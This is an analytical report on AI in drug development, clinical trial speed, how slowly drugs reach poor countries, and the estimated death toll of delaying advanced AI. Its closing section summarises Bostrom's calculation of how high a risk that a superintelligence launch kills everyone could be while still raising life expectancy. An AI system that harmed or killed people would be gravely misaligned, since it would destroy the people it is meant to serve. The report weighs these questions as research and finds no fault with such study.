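*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-designed drugs passed phase 1. PitchBook, a financial data company, compares the same range with an industry average of 40 to 65 per cent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. In phase 2, about 40 per cent passed, against an average of 29 per cent. But PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies, and four successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent.

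The most recent comparison is by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for other drugs from similar companies. They did about as well as the others in phase 2, and too few have finished phase 3 to compare. Success rates across the industry have not changed.

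This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at understanding disease. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic or to break down too fast, which helps it pass phase 1. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if researchers chose the wrong target. Still, if AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 50 to 80 per cent and left the later rates unchanged, 60 per cent more drugs would win approval from the same number entering trials.

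#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far, because AI proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. The company says this took less than 18 months. In a phase 2 trial, 71 patients took one of several doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

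The result is promising, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. The first patient in a phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 people for a year at 47 centres in China, and AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Phase 1 trials began around the start of 2022, so by October 2029 rentosertib will have spent nearly eight years in trials, about five times as long as its discovery took.

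#### Other late-stage drugs

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has finished phase 3. In two trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. The FDA should decide in early 2027 whether to approve it. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics simulations together with machine learning to search for molecules that would act on a known target. Its head of research told a trade publication that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use", though some may call it that.

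GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines improved with AI, is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. Results should come in late 2028 or early 2029.

Several other candidates have failed. Exscientia's DSP-1181, which IntuitionLabs describes as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than 12 months to discover, compared with an industry average of about 4.5 years. Its developer abandoned it two years later. The company Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to move beyond an early trial.

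#### The AI laboratories

Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, had not announced a human trial by mid-November 2026, although it has more money than most drug companies of its age. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, once expected trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November and said it was still moving its first drugs towards trials. In February, the company had reported that its latest system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier model, on a hard test of predicting how drug molecules fit proteins. Such predictions should help chemists design better molecules, but they don't identify which protein to target.

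In 2025 OpenAI announced that a specialised model had redesigned two of the proteins that researchers use to make old cells behave like young ones. In laboratory cells, the new versions raised the activity of certain marker genes more than fiftyfold. In 2026 OpenAI connected a general model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and used them to test over 36,000 chemical mixtures, which lowered the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Robots like these could speed up cell experiments, which usually can't start until a person sets them up.

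### How much progress do experts expect?

#### A century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He bases this on the claim that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells. He thinks AI that could do all the work of a top biologist would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. One reason is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another is that some discoveries came decades later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes.

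Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because experiments take time and researchers learn from each round before they plan the next. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the results Amodei imagines include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Hassabis went further in 2025, when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that an end to all disease might be within reach in about a decade.

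Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how long trials take. He assumes that a very good drug could get through development in about a year, as the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did, and that researchers would need only "a few tries". Three tries would fit easily into a decade at one year each, but would take 30 years at today's median of 10 years each. At that pace, even a drug discovered on the first day would only just reach patients by the end of the decade.

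#### Poor models of disease

Jack Scannell, who runs a small biotechnology company, thinks the main problem is that experiments in cells and animals are bad at predicting what will happen in people. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, he notes that about 90 per cent of drugs fail in people even though nearly all of them presumably worked in the laboratory. From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved every nine years, a fall of about a hundredfold, even though DNA sequencing and other research tools became vastly more efficient. Scannell named this decline Eroom's law, after Moore's law of computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards. Since 2010 the number of new drugs per billion dollars has stayed roughly flat.

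Scannell finds that raising the correlation between a laboratory model and the results in patients by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing a hundred times as many molecules. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the true quality of molecules follows a bell curve, and a laboratory test measures it with correlation r. If researchers test n molecules and choose the one with the best score, its expected quality is

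r × M(n)

standard deviations above average, where M(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from the curve. For 10,000 molecules M is 3.85, and for a million it is 4.86. With a correlation of 0.4, testing a million molecules gives 0.4 × 4.86 = 1.94. With a correlation of 0.5, testing only 10,000 gives 0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93, almost the same.

If AI learns from a poor model, Scannell says, it "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more optimistic about companies that start with patient data and use AI to learn more from it. Amodei expects AI to invent better models itself, and if it can, the two views are compatible. But checking whether a new model predicts results in people requires human data, so the first improvements would still have to wait for trials.

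#### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly. They agree that clinical trials are a bottleneck but criticise people who stop there instead of asking how to speed up drug testing. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Drug discovery has features of both. A computer can quickly check whether a molecule should fit a protein, but it may take years to learn whether blocking that protein helps patients.

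Scannell makes a similar argument using the history of electricity. Factories first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity rose greatly only over the next 20 to 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around smaller motors. If drug companies take as long to reorganise around AI, a five-to-ten-year forecast is too short. But they might move faster, since a company that halved its development time would earn more from each patent and its competitors would have to follow.

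### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. The standard formula for the number of patients in each half of a trial supports him:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who die without and with the drug. It gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If about 2 per cent of untreated patients die each year, the whole trial needs roughly these numbers:

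| Effect of the drug | Patients in a five-year trial | Patients in a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths fall by a tenth | 27,000 | 146,000 |
| Deaths fall by half | 860 | 4,600 |

A one-year trial with 4,600 patients could show that a drug halves deaths, but only if the drug acts quickly. A treatment that slows ageing or prevents dementia might show no benefit in its first year, and a short trial could also miss harm that appears later.

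Teslo replies that better drugs raise the chance that a trial succeeds but don't make it much faster. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. These tests predict human results so well that 84 per cent of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet few people break a bone in a given year, so the trials need 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two new osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials.

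Part of this lack of interest may also be because osteoporosis already has several cheap drugs, which a new one would have to compete with. Still, the example shows that a good laboratory model is not enough to attract investment when proving that a drug works takes years.

### What could shorten the waiting?

#### Surrogate measures

Researchers can save years by measuring a predictor of the outcome they care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. This can also attract much more investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that the FDA had accepted such surrogate measures for about 92 per cent of approvals in blood cancers, compared with about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

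AI could search old trials for better surrogates, but companies keep much of the data private. Getting bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, a lack of funding and a slow approval process rather than on difficult science.

Relying on a bad surrogate can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) tested two of these drugs against a placebo in about 1,500 patients. After ten months on average, 8.3 per cent of those on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5 per cent on placebo. Regulators are therefore right to ask for evidence that changing a surrogate changes the outcome, which requires at least a few long trials.

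#### Simulated patients

Simulations already replace some experiments where scientists understand the biology well. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. The model works because a fairly small set of equations describes how food and insulin change blood sugar. Nobody has equally good equations for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

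A more modest use is to predict how each patient in a trial would do on a placebo. Comparing each patient's result with the prediction removes some of the random variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer people. If the correlation between predictions and results is r, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.5 would cut a trial of 1,000 people to 750. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022. The method shortens recruitment, but patients still have to take the drug for just as long.

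#### Larger and better organised trials

An article in *Applied Clinical Trials* describes companies using AI to find suitable patients, set up trial sites and prepare the next study before the last one ends. Its author works for IQVIA, which sells such services. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a company that has built its business on speeding up trials with AI. If each of a drug's three main trials takes 16.3 months to enrol patients, halving that time would bring the drug to market about two years sooner.

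Britain's RECOVERY trial shows that trials can run much faster even without new technology. It began in March 2020 and tested several COVID-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, with very little paperwork. By mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among more than 6,400 patients in that comparison, 22.9 per cent of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 per cent of the others. Few other diseases would allow such speed, because the pandemic filled hospitals with eligible patients and most deaths came within weeks. But simple trials in ordinary hospitals could probably also recruit patients with heart attacks, strokes and pneumonia more quickly.

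#### Changed rules

In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In the United States, companies usually also need to file an application with the FDA first. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites begin giving patients drugs about twice as fast. Starting early trials sooner also means earlier access to the human data that AI needs to design better drugs.

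Faster review would save less time. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers meant to shorten its review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. That would take less than a year off a process that lasts about 16 years.

Regulators could save more time by letting companies sell some drugs after phase 2 and collect the remaining evidence later. Japan has done this for certain cell and gene therapies since 2014, but two of the first therapies approved this way were taken off the market in 2024 because later data had not confirmed that they worked. About 42 per cent of drugs that enter phase 3 now fail, so selling every drug after phase 2 would expose many patients to useless or harmful treatments. If AI lowered that share to 5 per cent, selling drugs after phase 2 would get them to patients up to four years sooner at much less risk.

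## How long do lifesaving technologies take to reach poor countries?

Lifesaving drugs and vaccines have often taken about 20 years to reach most of the people who need them in poor countries. Effective HIV treatment, for example, dates from 1996 but didn't reach half of all people with the virus until 2016. Some recent products have arrived within months, though few people got them at first.

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its wide use in a given country. It includes the time until someone in the country first uses the technology, and the time from then until most people who need it use it. Most studies measure only the time to first use, because first-sale dates are much easier to find than the share of patients treated.

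### How technologies and drugs spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology arrived in a country 45 years after its invention, but newer ones arrived faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks took only two years, while heart surgery took 13, kidney transplants 14 and liver transplants 19. The medical figures cover at most 24 countries each, so they are weak evidence about the poorest countries.

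Fink and colleagues also estimated how much each country uses a technology once it has arrived. Developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do. They score higher on 4G, but the 4G data include everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

*Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, tracked the launch of 642 drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. It took two years for a quarter of new drugs to go on sale in the average high-income country, and nine years in the average low-income one. Many drugs stayed off the market in some countries for much longer. Counting each drug in each country as one possible launch, only 41 per cent of launches had happened after ten years and under half after twenty. One cholesterol drug that earned over $1 billion a year in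 the United States went on sale in Egypt 12 years after its American approval.

Even among drugs good enough for US approval, only 54 per cent of the possible launches happened within ten years. Some of the missing launches did not harm patients, because the drugs were soon obsolete or treated diseases that were rare in the country.

Companies must pay separately for approval, distribution and promotion in almost every country, so they launch a drug only where they expect to earn more than these costs. This helps explain why, in a study by Cockburn and colleagues, long patents on drugs shortened the wait for new drugs by 55 per cent, while strict price controls lengthened it by about 25 per cent. Most countries have since adopted 20-year patents, so there is little left to gain from lengthening them. A drug that goes on sale early at a high price may also reach only a few wealthy patients,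 as happened with HIV treatment.

### The hepatitis B vaccine

The United States licensed the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981. Three doses cost about $100, many times what poor countries spent on health per person in a year. Competition between manufacturers cut the price to around a dollar a dose in the 1990s. In 1992, WHO's member states agreed that every country should vaccinate its infants by 1997. Yet in 2000 only about 30 per cent of the world's infants received all three doses, and very few of them lived in Africa.

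Coverage of hepatitis B vaccine rose quickly once Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, began offering money in 2001. *Immunization coverage and risk factors for failure to immunize* describes how Kenya used this money to add the vaccine to its routine schedule. Kenya gave the vaccine in a combined injection with others that clinics already offered at 6, 10 and 14 weeks of age, so parents did not have to make extra visits. Worldwide coverage passed 50 per cent around 2005 and is now about 84 per cent.

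A dose of the vaccine within a day of birth protects babies whose mothers carry the virus, but more than four in five African newborns still don't get it. Many are born at home, and the combined injection isn't suitable for newborns.

Most of the deaths from this delay are still to come, because hepatitis B usually kills decades after infection. About 10.4 per cent of people in Africa had a chronic infection before vaccination became common, and in a Gambian study the vaccine prevented 93 per cent of chronic infections. At those rates, vaccinating a million babies would have prevented about 97,000 chronic infections. If a fifth of those infections would have been fatal, a year's delay leads to about 19,000 deaths for every million babies born that year, many of them 30 to 60 years later.

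### HIV treatment

Doctors in rich countries began using combinations of three HIV drugs in 1996, and AIDS deaths there soon fell steeply. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per person per year, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs*. UN agencies, academics and major donors argued that money for poor countries should go to prevention rather than treatment, as *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* recounts.

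Indian companies could legally copy the drugs because India did not grant patents on medicines until 2005. In 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the three drugs for $350 a year, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. Patent holders had announced discounts the year before, but *Driving a decade of change* notes that their prices remained far above those of the generics. Indian manufacturers also combined several drugs in one pill, which had been hard for patent holders because different companies owned the ingredients.

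Even $350 was too much for most patients and governments in Africa. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* reports that only 300,000 of the six million people who needed treatment were getting it, even after prices had fallen sharply. Mass treatment began after two large funders appeared, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002 and the US programme PEPFAR in 2003. According to UNAIDS's *Global HIV Factsheet* (2026), 7.6 million people were on treatment in 2010, 16.8 million in 2015 and 32.1 million, or 78 per cent of people with HIV, in 2025.

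#### Deaths during the wait

AIDS deaths reached 2.1 million in 2004, according to Africanews' *UN says nearly 40 million people had HIV in 2023* (2024). If they rose steadily from about 1.2 million in 1997, about 13 million people died over those eight years. Treating half of them in time would have kept more than six million alive, at least for some years. That estimate is generous, because many African countries had too few clinics and laboratories in 1997 to treat so many people.

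South African President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government obstructed treatment programmes even when companies offered drugs free or at a discount. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) uses the progress of neighbouring Botswana and Namibia as a guide to what the government could have done with the money and drugs available. It estimates that a feasible programme would have saved more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005.

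### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. Ghana received the first doses from COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines, only 11 weeks later. But by the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

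Rich countries had ordered most of the early vaccine supply before COVAX had enough money to compete. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted exports in spring 2021 when its epidemic surged. Some vaccines needed storage at around −70°C. When doses became plentiful, many arrived close to their expiry date, and Nigeria destroyed about a million in December 2021. By then many people had been infected and saw little reason to be vaccinated. Only about a third of people in low-income countries have ever had a dose.

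*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) uses an epidemic model to estimate that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths in their first year. It estimates that about 600,000 fewer people would have died if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its people by the end of 2021. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) modelled more equal sharing of vaccines between countries and found 1.3 million fewer deaths by the same date.

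Estimates of the benefit differ greatly. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) estimated that only 2.5 million deaths were averted through 2024, partly because they assumed a lower fatality rate for infections. If they are right, unequal supply probably caused far fewer deaths too.

### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir is an HIV prevention injection given every six months. In June 2024 its maker, Gilead, announced that none of the 2,134 young women who received it in a trial in South Africa and Uganda had become infected. The United States approved it for prevention in June 2025. According to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*, Eswatini received the first African supplies that November, five months after approval and 17 months after the trial result.

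The number of people in Africa who have started lenacapavir has grown quickly. The figures below come from the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026), UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) and Positively Positive (2026), a Canadian HIV site that reprints UNAIDS's figures.

| Date in 2026 | African countries | People who had received it | Source |
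|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 5 | over 6,000 | Positively Positive |
| April | 8 | over 11,000 | Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| July | 9 | nearly 66,000 | aidsmap |
| October | 9 | 175,000 | UNAIDS |

South Africa launched the lenacapavir injection only in June but had started 55,123 people on it by 7 September, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). But by October the drug had reached under 1 per cent of the 20 million people who UNAIDS estimates need preventive HIV drugs.

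Supply has been the main limit so far. By July, the nine countries had received about 14 per cent of the doses planned for the year. Eswatini held back 10,000 doses so that people who had started could get their next injection, which left fewer for newcomers. Mozambique also ran short of supplies for the HIV test people must take before starting.

Generic versions should make Gilead's HIV prevention drug easier for poor countries to afford. Gilead charges about $28,000 a year in the United States, but ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026) reports that the generic should cost $40. The first generic shipment reached Zambia on 25 November 2026, a year after Gilead's own version reached Africa.

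The US government and the Global Fund aim to reach three million people by the end of 2028. The trial's researchers estimated that about 2.4 per cent of similar women would become infected each year without preventive drugs. At that rate, protecting three million people would prevent about 72,000 infections a year, or 6 per cent of the world total. This would avert far fewer deaths at first, because most people who become infected can now get treatment.

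### What shortened the lag and what didn't

Early licences for generic manufacturers made the clearest difference. Cipla offered cheap generics about five years after triple therapy was first used. Gilead licensed lenacapavir to six generic companies eight months before the drug was approved, and the first generic was approved 16 months after the original, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026). The licences cover 120 countries but not Brazil, where some of the trials took place. If a company refuses to license a drug, patients may have to wait for the patent to expire, as they did for generic semaglutide.

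Donor money and pooled purchasing, in which one buyer orders for many countries, also helped. A large, predictable order lets a manufacturer build a bigger factory and charge less per dose. *Accelerating Policy Decisions to Adopt Haemophilus influenzae Type b Vaccine* (Shearer, Stack and colleagues, 2010) compared how long 147 countries took to adopt a vaccine against a common cause of childhood meningitis and pneumonia. Support from Gavi shortened the time to a decision by 63 per cent, and having at least two neighbours that had already adopted the vaccine halved the time. Global recommendations and local studies of the disease made no measurable difference. Pooled purchasing works badly if its money arrives after richer buyers have placed their orders, as happened with COVAX.

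Products spread faster when they fit what clinics already do. Kenya's combined injection needed no new visits, and a single daily HIV pill needs no refrigerator and lets nurses treat patients without a specialist. Malaria vaccines, by contrast, need four visits and cold storage. Lenacapavir can be kept at room temperature, but a health worker still has to test and inject each person twice a year.

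Regulatory approval alone does little to get a drug to people in poor countries. Think Global Health's *Lenacapavir can transform HIV prevention if countries support access* notes that over 50 countries have approved cabotegravir, a preventive HIV injection that predates lenacapavir, yet few people in poor countries receive it.

### What a long lag costs

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, 200,000 in rich countries and 800,000 in poor ones. A new treatment averts 60 per cent of the deaths wherever it is widely used. Rich countries adopt it at once and avert 120,000 deaths a year, or 2.4 million over 20 years. Poor countries could avert 480,000 a year, but the treatment takes 5 or 20 years to become widely used there. The total number of deaths averted in the first 20 years depends on how long this lag lasts and how use grows during it.

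| Use in poor countries during the lag | Deaths averted with a 5-year lag | Deaths averted with a 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| None until the lag ends | 9.6 million | 2.4 million |
| None for the first half, then a steady rise | 10.2 million | 4.8 million |
| A steady rise from the start | 10.8 million | 7.2 million |

The middle row is closest to what happened with HIV treatment, though somewhat optimistic, since only half of people with HIV were on treatment after 20 years. In that row, shortening the lag from 20 years to 5 averts another 5.4 million deaths. Once the treatment is in wide use everywhere, it averts 600,000 deaths a year, so discovering it nine years sooner would save as many people if the lag stayed at 20 years.

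### Would advanced AI shorten the lag?

AI could help most by inventing products that are easier to deliver, such as vaccines that need no refrigeration. Cheaper manufacture would matter less for many drugs. The price of HIV treatment fell by over 95 per cent once generic companies could sell it, so most of the original price did not come from the cost of making the pills. At $40 per person a year, lenacapavir for 20 million people would cost $800 million a year, or about 5 per cent of the $17.6 billion spent on HIV in low- and middle-income countries in 2025. If AI halved the price, it would save $400 million a year, which is less than the $1.2 billion fall in that spending between 2024 and 2025. Cheaper manufacture could do more for antibodies and gene therapies, which would be expensive even without patents because they cost so much to make.

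AI could also lower the cost of entering a small market. Suppose a company expects to earn $1.5 million from a drug in a poor country, but approval and distribution there would cost $2 million, so it won't launch the drug. If AI prepared the application and planned the supply chain for $1 million less, the launch would be profitable. Regulators could use AI to review applications faster, and health ministries could use it to forecast demand, which might prevent some shortages like those that interrupted the lenacapavir programmes.

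Advice can spread faster than any drug because most people in poor countries already live within reach of a mobile network. A young woman could use a phone to find out where to get lenacapavir or to get a reminder when her next injection is due. But someone would still have to give her the injection, and the trial of AI advice in Nairobi's clinics found at most a modest benefit for patients.

Political decisions caused some of the longest delays in these cases. Mbeki's government obstructed the use of cheap drugs that it could have obtained, India kept vaccines for its own people during an emergency, and international HIV aid fell by 18 per cent in 2025, just as lenacapavir arrived. Better planning might have reduced the effects of each decision, but clinics would still have lacked any drugs that a government refused to buy or export.

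Faster discovery could lengthen some lags. Suppose AI produced five new vaccines that all won approval on the same day. A health ministry that can train staff and find money for only one new vaccine a year would have to choose which to introduce first, and the fifth would reach its people four years after the first.

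## How many deaths belong in the cost of a year's delay?

A year's delay in advanced AI would eventually lead to about 5 million deaths if AI's medical discoveries were treatments for single diseases and came into use slowly. The figure would rise to about 10 million if the treatments came into use quickly, and to about 33 million if AI also found a treatment for ageing. All three figures depend on rough assumptions, which readers can replace with their own in the calculation below.

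### From a delay to a count of deaths

Let A(t) be the number of deaths that AI-aided medicine would avert in the year t years from now if nobody delayed AI. A delay of d years shifts the whole curve, so the number averted in that year becomes A(t − d). Adding up the differences from now until year T gives

loss = ∫ A(t) dt, taken from t = T − d to t = T,

because everything before the last d years cancels out. Once A has levelled off, the loss is about d × A(T). A year's delay therefore costs one year of the eventual benefit, not one year of today's deaths.

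Suppose the first treatments arrive in ten years and the deaths they avert rise steadily over the next 20 years to 6 million a year. A one-year delay would lead to no extra deaths in the first ten years, then about 300,000 a year over the next 20 years as the treatments spread, or 6 million altogether.

A(t) counts the deaths that treatment prevents in a given year, not the smaller fall in the world's total.

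Human researchers would also make progress during the delay. Suppose medicine advances s times as fast with advanced AI as without it. After t years without a delay, it has made s × t years of progress at the old pace. With a delay of d years, it has made

d + s × (t − d) = s × [t − d × (1 − 1/s)].

If AI makes medical progress s times as fast, a delay of d years therefore sets medicine back by only d × (1 − 1/s) years. A year's delay sets it back six months if AI doubles the pace, and almost 11 months if AI makes progress ten times as fast. A delay of several decades would set medicine back less per year of delay, because human researchers would find some of the treatments before AI arrived.

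### Three scenarios

For each cause of death, the yearly cost is

deaths × share treatable × share reached × share AI brings forward.

The share treatable is the proportion of deaths that new treatments would avert among patients who received them. The share AI brings forward is 1 − 1/s. Cancer causes 10.6 million deaths a year, so the estimate with slow spread is 10.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 million deaths.

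In the table, new treatments reach 40 per cent of patients in the slow-spread scenario and 80 per cent in the other two. AI makes progress ten times as fast in the scenario with a treatment for ageing and twice as fast in the other two.

| Cause of death | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Treatable, disease by disease | Treatable, ageing treated | Cost with slow spread (millions) | Cost with fast spread (millions) | Cost with ageing treated (millions) |
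|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 19.2 | 50% | 90% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 10.6 | 50% | 90% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Infections | 8.2 | 40% | 60% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Chronic respiratory disease | 4.2 | 30% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Diabetes and kidney disease | 3.5 | 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Unintentional injuries, including transport | 3.5 | 10% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
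| Dementia and other neurological disease | 3.0 | 30% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Digestive disease | 2.4 | 40% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Other noncommunicable disease | 2.0 | 30% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maternal and neonatal causes | 1.9 | 30% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Suicide and violence | 1.4 | 10% | 10% | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nutritional deficiencies | 0.3 | 10% | 10% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
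| **All causes** | **60.0** | **41%** | **76%** | **4.9** | **9.9** | **32.8** |

#### Where the inputs come from

No study measures what undiscovered drugs could do, so the treatable shares are judgements. The share is half for heart disease and cancer, assuming that AI finds lasting treatments for many patients but not for others, such as people whose cancer has spread. Dementia and chronic lung disease have a lower share because patients have often lost tissue that no drug can yet replace. The share for newborns and mothers is low because most of those who die needed care that already exists.

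The earlier estimate for new vaccines and drugs provides a check on the figure for infections. A treatable share of 40 per cent and a reach of 40 per cent would avert 1.3 million deaths a year, close to the 1.2 million in that estimate.

If AI found a treatment for ageing, 76 per cent of deaths would be treatable, slightly fewer than the 80 per cent that would not occur if adults kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

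Blood pressure control reached a fifth of patients after half a century, and HIV treatment reached half after 20 years. A reach of 40 per cent lies between the two. The higher reach of 80 per cent is close to what HIV treatment and the hepatitis B vaccine have now achieved.

Faster discovery alone would cut the time to develop a drug from 16 years to about 12. That makes s about 1.3, so the share AI brings forward is only a quarter. Doubling the pace also requires better drug candidates or faster trials. The tenfold figure comes from Amodei's forecast.

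The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that its panel expects life expectancy to jump by ten years if AI progress is rapid. By the rule that halving death rates adds eight years, this would require averting 58 per cent of deaths at every age. That is close to the most optimistic scenario, in which treating ageing would avert 61 per cent, and well above the 33 per cent that fast spread of treatments for single diseases would avert. However, the panel doubted that the benefits would spread evenly across the world.

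#### Which inputs matter most

The inputs are multiplied, so a 10 per cent change in any of them changes the result by 10 per cent. The inputs with the widest plausible range therefore matter most.

| Input | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths | 60 million | 63 million | 1.05 |
| Share treatable | 41% | 76% | 1.8 |
| Share AI brings forward | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |
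| Share reached | 20% | 80% | 4 |

The estimate for a year's delay is 1.2 million deaths with all the low values and 34 million with all the high ones. Evidence on how fast trials and health systems can change would narrow this range much more than better data on causes of death, which would narrow it very little.

The scenarios use the number of deaths in 2023, although most of the benefit would come decades later, when more people will die each year. If yearly deaths reached 80 million by then, each total would be a third higher. But wider use of existing medicine would leave fewer deaths for new treatments to avert.

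#### The cost in years of life

Under slow spread, the 4.9 million deaths represent 138 million years of life by the Global Burden of Disease standard. For cancer, the realistic gain was about 15 years per death averted, compared with 25 under that standard. Reducing the years for every cause by the same proportion gives a total of about 83 million, or 17 per death averted. Under fast spread, the total doubles to about 165 million.

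Treating ageing makes the range far wider. If each person saved gained 30 years, a year's delay would mean the loss of about a billion years of life. If each gained the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, the loss would be 46 billion years, about 550 times as much as under slow spread, although the number of deaths would be only seven times as high.

### How much risk would longer lives justify?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how high the risk of AI killing everyone could be before launching superintelligence lowered the life expectancy of people now alive. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (just over 30). If a successful launch raised this to 1,400 years and x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

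(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%.

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent. Bostrom also considers what happens if life after a successful launch is better as well as longer.

| Remaining life with superintelligence | Fall in yearly risk of death | Highest acceptable risk | If life is also twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
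| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

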